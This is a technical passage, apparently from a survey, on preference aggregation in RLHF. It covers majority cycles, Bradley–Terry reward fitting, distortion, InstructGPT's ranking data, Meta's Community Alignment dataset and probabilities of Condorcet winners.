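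Their example has six responses, described by two features. Three of them, A, B and C, are far apart, and each has a near-copy, A′, B′ and C′. More than half the raters rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the rest rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A, so everyone prefers C′ to C. C′ has slightly less of the first feature than C and slightly more of the second. The comparisons between distant responses largely determine the features' weights, and they give the first feature so much weight that C scores above C′. The small difference between C and C′ has too little effect on the loss to change this.

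The majorities in this example contain no cycle, and A, the majority's favourite, still receives the highest score. The proof therefore shows that fitting can misorder responses, which is a different problem from the one in Nakamura's theorem.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that these negative results assume a finite group of voters and a fixed set of comparisons. That leaves open whether better comparisons or a more flexible reward model could avoid them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) try both in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. A more flexible model isn't enough by itself, because fitting can still contradict a unanimous preference when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The same is true of neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited.

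Changing the data helps more. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which the compared responses differ equally in every direction of the feature space and are always the same distance apart. Under some further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards then agree with every unanimous preference, but they can still contradict the majorities, even when those form a complete ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, so the result about unanimity matters most for a small panel, or for an AI developer who combines a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

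### How much satisfaction a bad fit can cost

Majority preferences don't measure how much raters care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how satisfied users are on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume the user chooses between two responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number $\beta$ determines how reliably users choose the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

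Some loss is unavoidable. If each user judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses. Suppose users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes $\beta$ about 4.6. The formula then gives 2.34. For RLHF, when the trained model is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model, the worst case is higher than this but no higher than its square, about 5.5. Nash learning, a method that trains on pairwise preferences without a single score, achieves the lower figure.

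RLHF does much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the starting one. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which C appears in the comparisons far more often than A or B. Most users like C best and slightly prefer A to B, while a tiny minority likes only B. If users compared A with B, about 73% would choose A. But nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C, and the minority's support gives B a slightly better record against C than A has. The reward model therefore scores B above A. The starting model almost never produces C, and training can't change it enough to do so, so training selects B over A.

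The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the developer can choose which pairs to show in any combination, rather than drawing the two responses independently, the distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs under what would be a more natural design, where the comparisons come from the same model that training starts from. But the mechanism is the same as in the three-response cycle. When raters rarely compare two responses directly, the scores of those responses depend mainly on how each does against others.

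### One label per pair, or a vote before fitting

Xiao and colleagues defend the standard method. Raters are expensive, so developers often collect only one label for each pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and each response can receive any score, Bradley–Terry fitting always ranks a Condorcet winner first. It also reproduces the complete ranking whenever the labels form one.

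This happens because each label is now all or nothing. If a response wins every comparison, every label involving it raises its score, so its score keeps rising above the rest. More generally, the Borda count of such labels is the number of comparisons each response wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

Developers with several raters per pair can get the same result by taking a majority vote on each pair, then fitting the reward model to that single label. In the example with five raters, A beats both B and C, so it gets the highest score, whereas the usual fit put B on top. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method also respects unanimous preferences if the developer has every rater's complete ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce their labels to a majority vote.

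Ge and colleagues studied the same change for weighted-sum rewards, where it works less well. It reproduces the majorities' ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking, but it can contradict a unanimous preference. So can any weighted-sum method that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They therefore proposed a variant of the Copeland rule that rules out such contradictions in advance. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that some suitable set of weights could place there.

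The guarantee for a Condorcet winner depends on having the right comparisons. Xiao and colleagues assume a label for every pair, which means three comparisons for three responses and 36 for nine. Suppose A and C each beat B, but nobody compares A with C. The labels then don't determine which of the two ranks higher. If C also beats D and E, and A appears in no other comparison, counting wins puts C ahead even if every rater would prefer A to C.

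"Condorcet winner" also has an unusual meaning when each pair has only one label, because the "majority" is then a single person. Suppose that, in a large pool of raters, 60% rank the responses ABC and the other 40% rank them CBA. A is the Condorcet winner, and the raters' majorities form no cycle. If the developer picks one rater at random for each pair, independently of the other pairs, A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. B or C wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Taking the majority of five randomly chosen raters for each pair raises A's chance of winning both to about 47%, and using 25 raises it to about 72%.

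Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that fitting follows the collected labels, but those labels may not represent the raters. They describe the good behaviour of single-label data as largely a side effect of keeping costs down. Neither method finds a best response when none exists. In a three-response cycle, each response has one majority win, so all three get equal scores. This tie is more informative than an arbitrary winner because a developer can notice it and look at the votes.

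### Sparse labels and responses nobody has rated

Dai and Fleisig note that in practice each rater sees only a small sample of the responses, so raters never make most of the comparisons. This breaks the theorem's condition that the developer knows every rater's preference on every pair. The reward model estimates the unstated preferences on the assumption that people who like one response will also like similar ones.

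Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of predicting preferences for new responses from the problem of combining raters who disagree, and they say RLHF research has focused almost entirely on prediction. They also propose a version of the Condorcet condition for reward models, based on whether raters prefer one response to another by a large enough margin on average. The margin depends on how strongly each rater prefers it. Preferences based on this average can't form a cycle, because averaging the raters' scores gives each response a single score. But this requires a measure of strength that is comparable between raters, which a simple choice between two responses doesn't provide.

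Candidates are also harder to count than in an election. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the choice of representation affects how many distinct responses the reward model has to order.

They return to the cycle with two-thirds majorities and describe each response by two yes-or-no features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. A representation that records only the first feature makes A and C identical, which leaves two distinct responses, too few for a cycle. But raters still prefer C to A by two to one, and the reward model can't represent that preference. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so B ties with the merged response. A representation that records both features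 distinguishes all three responses, but then no scores can fit the cycle.

Dong and colleagues prove that the loss above the best possible level always splits into these two parts, one from merging responses that raters distinguish and one from preferences that no single score can fit. In this example, the total is about 0.06 per comparison under both representations, so the more detailed one only replaces the first kind of error with the second.

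They tested the trade-off on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, using two existing text encoders to produce the representations. As the representations became more detailed, the loss from merging fell and the loss from conflicting preferences rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a developer reduces the detail to improve the fit, the raters still disagree, even if the reward model can no longer represent their disagreements.

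## One rater ranks four to nine responses: InstructGPT

A developer can also collect comparisons by asking one rater to rank several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure.

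### From one ranking to 36 comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater saw four to nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training. The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts.

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI used rankings to collect comparisons faster. A rater reads nine texts to rank nine responses, but would read 72, many of them repeats, to judge the same 36 pairs separately.

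These comparisons are not independent, because in a strict ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, which means it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. The researchers therefore kept all the comparisons for a prompt in one training example and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model scored each response once instead of once per comparison. Averaging also gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four, although nine responses produce six times as many comparisons.

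The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened only the first group, partly by comparing their rankings with its researchers' rankings, so screening does not seem to explain the agreement.

The researchers also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on. The raters' tastes were therefore similar enough for a model trained on some raters to predict the choices of others. But to save money, the researchers gave most comparisons to only one rater each, so we usually can't tell from the data which prompts the raters disagreed about.

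### Why nine responses are as safe as two

Nobody seems to have published an application of Nakamura's theorem to InstructGPT. For a single prompt, the panel is one rater, who belongs to every winning coalition, so the Nakamura number is infinite. Whatever the rater ranks first is unbeaten, whether the list has two responses or nine. The ranking format also prevents cycles in the rater's stated preferences.

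The guarantee of a best option comes from letting one rater alone decide the ranking. At InstructGPT's level of agreement, a second rater would disagree with about 27% of the first rater's comparisons.

The developer combines raters' conflicting preferences by fitting one reward model to everyone's rankings. Suppose each prompt has a brief, a detailed and a friendly response, and three raters, working on different prompts, rank these styles in the three orders that form Condorcet's cycle. Each prompt has a clear winner because only one rater ranks its responses. But for a reward model that scores responses by style, the combined rankings contain the same cycle as if the three raters had voted together.

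The choice of responses on the list can also change the result of pooling. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like the Bradley–Terry fits described earlier, DPO ranks responses by their Borda scores when raters differ. In the example, two equally large groups have different scores for each response:

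| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 2 |

If A and B are the only responses, B comes out slightly ahead. Adding C, which is nobody's favourite, puts A ahead. Both groups prefer A to C, but the first group tends to prefer C to B, so B gains less from the new comparisons.

### Populations that look the same in pairs

A list of three can reveal something that separate pairs can't, which is how one person's preferences fit together. In each of these populations, every pair splits evenly:

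| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Favourite of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 50% | 50% | 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half BAC, half CAB | 50% | 50% | 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| All six rankings equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% | A, B and C 33% each |

A developer looking for a compromise might choose B for the first population, where nobody ranks it last, and A for the second. The developer can tell the two populations apart by asking raters for their favourite of the three responses, but not by having each rater anonymously judge one pair, however much data is collected.

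The developer also has to preserve this information when using the answers. InstructGPT's training split each ranking into pairs, and the loss for a set of responses depends only on how often each response beats each of the others. All three populations in the table would therefore produce equal scores for A, B and C, even if every rater had supplied a full ranking.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites their paper for the result but credits it to Qin and colleagues. They assume that each rater scores responses by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between raters. If half the raters have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, the raters split evenly on every pair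 of responses, whatever the weights are. Even with infinitely many raters, one comparison from each can't reveal how their weights differ.

If each rater instead picks a favourite from three responses, a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues shows that the developer can recover how the weights are distributed. The theorem requires that the features vary enough between responses, that raters' tastes don't affect which responses they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough.

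Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which people who like one response may be more or less likely to like another. These correlations can't be determined from comparisons of two responses, but they can from choices of the best of three. Their proof uses the fact that the share of people who rank the responses ABC equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B from all three. For the first population in the table, that is 50% minus 0%, or 50%.

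The practical gains have been smaller than the theory might suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user answer one question. Their method sorts users into groups and trains a model for each group. When users chose among three phrases, it predicted 58% of the preferences of each opposite personality, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose between two. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three rather than two.

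Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their method on real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. Given a person's ranking of four items, they predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On one set of sushi rankings, the method was right 68% of the time, against 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On jokes, both scored 61%. Differences in overall popularity were large in these datasets, which left less for correlations to explain. The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose a two-item menu. The standard model chose two kinds of tuna, while theirs chose one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people less keen on tuna.

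Three is therefore the smallest number of responses that can reveal such groups, and usually also the smallest number for which majority voting can have no best option. These facts are related. Two responses allow only two strict rankings, so the vote share describes the population completely. With three responses there are six possible rankings, so different mixes of rankings can give the same pairwise shares, and the majority preferences can form a cycle.

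As with pooled comparisons, showing raters only two responses at a time doesn't prevent a cycle, and it makes the groups that cause the cycle harder to identify.

### How long a list has to be

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) studies groups of raters, each with its own scores for the responses. Raters rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. A rater chooses a first place, with higher-scoring responses more likely to get it, then chooses a second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Rankings of three responses can't always identify two such groups, but rankings of four can. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that $2k-1$ responses are too few to identify $k$ groups in every case, so three groups need at least six responses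 and four need at least eight.

Fox and colleagues' theorem needs only three because it assumes that scores depend on known features, so answers about many different lists can be combined. Zhao and Xia let each response have any score, regardless of the other responses' scores.

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another is for cooked meals, and the third has plenty of room but is for toys. People disagree about which is best, and averaging their preferences could make the robot fail, so Myers and colleagues ask people to rank several possible movements. Building on an earlier theorem, they show that rankings of six are enough to identify two groups, and rankings of eight are enough for six. This standard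 is looser than the 2016 limit because it leaves out exceptional cases. By this standard, InstructGPT's longest lists could have separated up to six groups, given enough rankings and a model that used each ranking whole.

A developer who records which rater gave each answer can instead learn each rater's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied pairs from one person determine that person's weights. The number of pairs required grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic reward model. InstructGPT's raters ranked responses to an average of roughly 800 prompts each, so OpenAI had a lot of data per person. Public platforms are in a weaker position. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform may collect many comparisons but few repeated ones from any one user.

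An even split can also mean that raters had no preference and the interface forced them to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish this from a stable division between groups. Letting raters abstain helps separate the two explanations.

### The cost of a longer list

No one seems to have published measurements of how rating time, fatigue or reliability changes as a list grows from two responses to nine. InstructGPT's agreement figure combines lists of different lengths. Of 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, six found the work repetitive and seven did not, which is weak evidence about fatigue.

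In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult prompt. If time grew in proportion to the number of responses, ranking four would take about 14 minutes and ranking nine about 31 minutes. Judging all 36 pairs of nine responses separately, at 419 seconds each, would take more than four hours, so ranking would take far less time per comparison.

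Ranking nine responses probably takes longer than 31 minutes, because the rater also has to keep track of the responses and sort them. Sorting nine items two at a time takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, whatever the method. Raters also differ in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers checked these times for signs of fatigue and found that one unusually fast rater kept a steady pace.

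Raters are less reliable when two responses are close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better. Adding responses to a list tends to put neighbours closer together in quality, so a ranking of nine is likely to contain more of these unreliable judgements than a ranking of four, though raters can avoid some of them by marking ties.

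Researchers can also get more comparisons from each reading without lengthening the list. In the study with the 419-second comparisons, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original, producing about ten pairs per task instead of one. But the new pairs compare a response with its corrected version, so they don't show how a rater would order three different responses.

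### How many responses raters see now

Recent research mostly has raters compare two responses at a time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey from January 2026, says the standard reward model is trained on pairs and calls methods that use partial rankings "underexplored". *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, from October 2026, calls pairwise comparisons a key tool for evaluating and training language models, and gives the example of LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' choices between two responses. The 2025 and 2026 studies of text spans, stories and memory also showed raters pairs. These sources cover published methods, and leading laboratories may use longer lists internally.

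## Four responses and ten or more raters: the Community Alignment dataset

In most recent studies, raters see two responses at a time. In Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, they see four, and ten or more people often rate the same four. This is close to the setting of Nakamura's theorem, in which a panel votes on a fixed list. With four responses and ten raters, the theorem guarantees an unbeaten response only if ranking one response above another requires at least eight raters to agree.

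### How Meta collected the choices

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater picks one favourite from four responses and does not rank the rest. Raters were told to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. To catch careless raters, the researchers included tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and removed more than 350 people who failed several quality checks.

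Each conversation lasted two to four turns. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list, but raters wrote all the later ones, so different people judged the same responses only at the start of a conversation. At least ten raters judged the responses to each of 2,582 opening prompts.

### Why ordinary samples were too similar

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the five countries, to find out whether ordinary model answers cover what people want. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses: the default answer of Meta's language model Llama 3.3, two responses that expressed opposite values, and one that was balanced.

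For 70% of the prompts, the opposite values came from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in worldwide surveys. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Choosing the response at the traditional or survival end scored 0, choosing the balanced response scored 0.5, and choosing the response at the opposite end scored 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices' scores.

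The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and an AI judge placed the answers on the same scales. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

American participants chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, and participants in India, where it was least popular, chose it 35% of the time. Picking at random would give 25%, so the 41% figure doesn't mean that model answers please only 41% of people. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the scores because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, in which case two of the four responses expressed them. Leaving these choices out makes the scores noisier. An American's score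 on each dimension rests on only about three choices, so some of the spread between people is probably chance.

The researchers' measurements of the models' answers are stronger evidence that ordinary samples lack variety. When they drew four separate answers from one model, as developers usually do, the four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. When a user who was procrastinating asked for a chat, all four answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o began with "Of course!" Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

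The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction that the responses should "represent diverse values". For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now offered to talk through the task in one response, suggested trying it for five minutes in another, and praised slowing down in a third. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four responses in the first turn, with a default answer as the fourth, and for all four in later turns.

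Varied responses also make preferences easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and compared three sources of responses: separate samples from one model, separate samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. An AI judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value. They trained two Llama models on the choices, then had the judge compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model.

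When the smaller model was trained towards traditional values with direct preference optimisation, it won 49% of these comparisons using separate samples from one model, 56% using samples from 21 models, and 81% using negatively correlated samples. Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. Because the same judge labelled the data and marked the results, the experiment shows that training can pick up a known preference from varied responses, but not whether people would prefer the trained models.

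### How variety makes room for cycles

These results are a reason not to limit the candidate set to two ordinary samples. If four separate samples include a traditional answer 15% of the time, two would include one between 7.5% and 15% of the time. With two responses, majority voting always leaves at least one unbeaten, but the two may be nearly identical, in which case raters who wanted something else have no way to show it.

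A cycle requires raters to disagree, so one is unlikely when the responses are nearly identical. Varied responses bring out disagreement, which is the purpose of the dataset, but whether a cycle can form depends on how the responses differ.

Suppose three responses are traditional, balanced and secular, and each rater prefers responses closer to their own position. Then no rater ranks the balanced response last, which rules out a cycle. Call the balanced response B and the other two A and C, and suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Since nobody ranks B last, everyone who prefers A to B must rank the responses ABC. Those raters are a majority, so a majority prefers A to C, which contradicts the assumption that a majority prefers C to A.

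Responses that differ in values, length and tone may have no natural middle option. If one rater cares most about values, another about length and a third about tone, their rankings can form Condorcet's cycle. The instruction behind Community Alignment doesn't fix a single dimension, so the responses can differ along one dimension or several.

### What a first choice leaves out

Nakamura's theorem assumes that the developer knows how each rater compares every pair of responses. A rater who chooses one of four responses reveals only three of the six pairwise comparisons, because the rater could rank the three rejected responses in any of six orders.

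Suppose ten raters choose among A, B, C and D. Four choose A, three choose B, three choose C and nobody chooses D. Each row of the table gives full rankings that fit these choices.

| Four who chose A | Three who chose B | Three who chose C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | BACD | CABD | A is the Condorcet winner |
| ABCD | BACD | CBAD | B is the Condorcet winner |
| ADBC | BDCA | CDAB | D is the Condorcet winner |
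| ABCD | BCAD | CABD | A, B and C form a cycle, and every response loses |

Other rankings would make C the winner, so any of the four responses could win with the same first choices. In the third row, nobody ranks D first, but it beats A by six votes to four and B and C by seven to three each.

A response that receives more than half of the first choices beats every other response, regardless of the rest of the rankings. A response that receives exactly half beats or ties every other. If no response reaches half, first choices alone can't guarantee a best option, because the remaining rankings could always make every response lose to another. This happens if the responses are arranged in a ring and each rater ranks them in order around it, starting from their favourite. Each response then beats the next one, because the only raters who prefer the next one are those who chose it first, and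 they are fewer than half.

The survey suggests that at least half of raters often choose the same response. American participants chose the default 61% of the time on average, so more than half of them must have chosen it on at least a fifth of the prompts. The default was their Condorcet winner on those prompts. The true share of such prompts is probably higher, because it would be this low only if everyone chose the default on those prompts and exactly half did on the rest.

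A higher threshold makes the missing rankings matter less. If a response needs eight of ten votes to beat another, A, B and C are all certain to be unbeaten in the example, because each has at least three first places and so at most seven raters can prefer any other response to it.

### Turning choices into pairs hides the cycle

Developers often convert a choice among four responses into three pairs, pairing the chosen response with each rejected one. Zhang and colleagues did this in their training experiments, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does it with part of Community Alignment, turning 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs.

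In the example with ten raters, the four who chose A count as preferring A to B, and the three who chose B count as preferring B to A. The three who chose C are not counted for this pair. The recorded vote is therefore four to three for A, even in the second row of the table, where six of the ten raters prefer B.

In every pair, the recorded majority favours the response that more raters picked as their first choice. These majorities cannot form a cycle, so a search of the converted data would find no cycles within a prompt, even if the raters' actual preferences formed a cycle on every prompt.

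The same thing happens when a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. If each response can receive any score, the best fit makes the odds in each pair equal to the ratio of first choices, such as four to three for A over B. This matches the recorded pairs exactly, so the developer can't tell from the fit that anything is missing. The model also ranks the responses by first choices. If every pair were compared equally often, it would rank them by Borda scores instead. D always gets the lowest score, even in the row where a majority prefers it to every other response.

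A developer could try to estimate the missing preferences from a rater's other choices, since the median rater made 67. Raters' explanations, available for 44% of comparisons, may also help. But the assumptions behind the estimates could determine whether majority voting has a best option. For example, if the developer assumes that all raters share one score for each response, the estimated majorities can't form a cycle.

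### The search for a count of cycles

No one seems to have published a count of majority cycles among people rating the same model responses, in Community Alignment or any similar dataset. Few datasets would allow such a count. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), datasets that keep separate labels from several raters for each item are scarce.

PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same responses. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying raters, which hides any cycle in their individual preferences. MultiPref comes closer because two crowdworkers and two experts judge each of its 10,461 pairs. But finding a three-response cycle requires votes on all three pairs, and panels of four can tie. According to *Whose Gold?*, the two experts disagree on half the items.

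Multiple volunteers for the OpenAssistant project ranked the same replies. The project merged their rankings with a version of ranked pairs, which skips any majority preference that would complete a cycle (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The merged rankings therefore contain no cycles, even if the majority preferences did. Recording the skipped preferences would have shown where any cycles were.

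OpenAI's CoVal dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) may offer the best opportunity to count cycles. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. A language model wrote the responses to reflect different points of view. Full rankings cover all six pairs, so a researcher wouldn't have to guess at missing preferences. Hitzig and colleagues focus on why people preferred certain responses. In a follow-up study with three responses per prompt, they combined the rankings by average position, which is equivalent to the Borda count and so can't reveal a cycle.

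Other research looks for cycles among criteria or AI judges instead of people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) treats criteria such as honesty and helpfulness as the voters and collects cases where the resulting preferences form a cycle. Because it keeps only those cases, their number doesn't show how common cycles are. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) measures how often AI judges' preferences form cycles and how often they produce no Condorcet winner.

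The closest count of cycles in people's judgements is for search results. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined several workers' judgements of which documents were better for a query. When workers had to choose one document from each pair, 96% of groups of three documents were consistent and the other 4% formed cycles. The consistent share ranged from 91% to 100% across queries. When workers could also mark ties, the overall share fell to 75%, but many of the inconsistent groups involved ties and weren't cycles.

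Four responses contain four possible groups of three, so if 4% of groups form a cycle, at most 16% of prompts would have one. Some of those prompts would still have an unbeaten response, because the fourth response can beat all three in the cycle. The rate for Community Alignment could be quite different, since people may disagree more about values than about which document answers a query.

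## How often majorities cycle: random rankings and 253 election surveys

Nakamura's theorem covers every possible profile, but some profiles are far more likely than others because real raters have reasons for their rankings. Estimates of how often majorities cycle range from almost never to almost always, depending on which rankings people are assumed to hold.

### Rankings chosen at random

The simplest assumption is that each rater independently picks a ranking, with every ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this impartial culture. Three responses can be ranked in 6 ways, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

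Three raters who each rank responses A, B and C can produce 216 combinations of rankings. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each of these three preferences needs at least two votes, or six in all. No ranking contains more than two of the preferences, so each rater must supply exactly two. Only ABC, BCA and CAB do that, and each must appear once, which can happen in six ways. The reverse cycle can also happen in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

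*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects the classical values for larger cases. The table shows the chance that there is no Condorcet winner.

| Responses | 3 raters | 5 raters | 15 raters | Very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 6 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
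| 7 | 24% | 30% | 35% | 37% |

With nine responses, the number in InstructGPT's longest lists, majority voting has no best option 45% of the time if a very large panel ranks them at random. Adding responses raises this risk much more than adding raters does.

For three responses, one might expect a higher figure. Three majority votes can turn out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles, which suggests 25%. But the votes are linked. Of the three rankings that place A above B, two also place A above C, so a panel that prefers A to B is more likely to prefer A to C. For a very large panel, this raises the chance that A beats both rivals from 25% to 30.4%. Any of the three responses could be the winner, so the chance that one exists is three times as high, as in the formula that Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, restate:

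$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.912$$

They also prove that, for very large panels, this chance keeps falling as the number of responses grows, and approaches zero.

A majority winner can be less likely than it is under random rankings. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, finds the lowest possible chance of a winner when an odd number of raters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. The chance is lowest when the only possible rankings are the rotated ones from Condorcet's paradox, all equally likely. With three responses, a three-rater panel then has no winner 22% of the time, and the chance of a winner approaches zero as the panel grows.

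### When the number of responses keeps growing

A language model can produce far more than nine responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues fix the number of raters at three or more and let the number of responses, $m$, grow. For random rankings, they prove that the probability of at least one majority cycle is no less than

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2m}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches one exponentially fast. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, so it doesn't show how many responses make a cycle likely.

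A cycle can leave some response unbeaten, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is a separate matter. It also falls to zero, but more slowly. With $n$ raters, it shrinks in proportion to

$$m^{\,1-n/\lceil n/2\rceil}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For three raters this is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so four times as many responses roughly halve the chance of a winner. Sauermann had already found the rate for random rankings and odd panels, together with the constant for each panel size. With three raters, the chance of a winner is about a quarter for 100 responses and just under 3% for 10,000. For an even number of raters, the rate is $1/m$, because a tie is enough to stop a response from being a Condorcet winner. A tied response may still be unbeaten.

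Liu and colleagues' main advance is showing that similar results hold when some responses are better than others. They use the Luce model, in which raters fill a ranking from the top, as in the Plackett–Luce model described earlier. The chance of choosing a response for the next place is proportional to its weight, a fixed positive number. For example, if A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a rater ranks A first four sevenths of the time. A three-rater panel then produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal.

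Their theorems require all the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers, however many responses there are. Suppose the strongest response has nine times the weight of the weakest. Each rater then has a 10% chance of preferring the weakest to the strongest, and a majority of three raters has a 2.8% chance. If the developer adds 100 responses of the lowest weight, an average of about three will beat the strongest, and adding enough responses would eventually overcome any other fixed advantage too.

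The conclusion can fail without that limit. If the strongest response's weight grew with the square of the number of responses while the others stayed at 1, nearly every rater would rank it first, and it would almost certainly win. So the assumption excludes prompts where one answer stays far ahead no matter how many alternatives are added.

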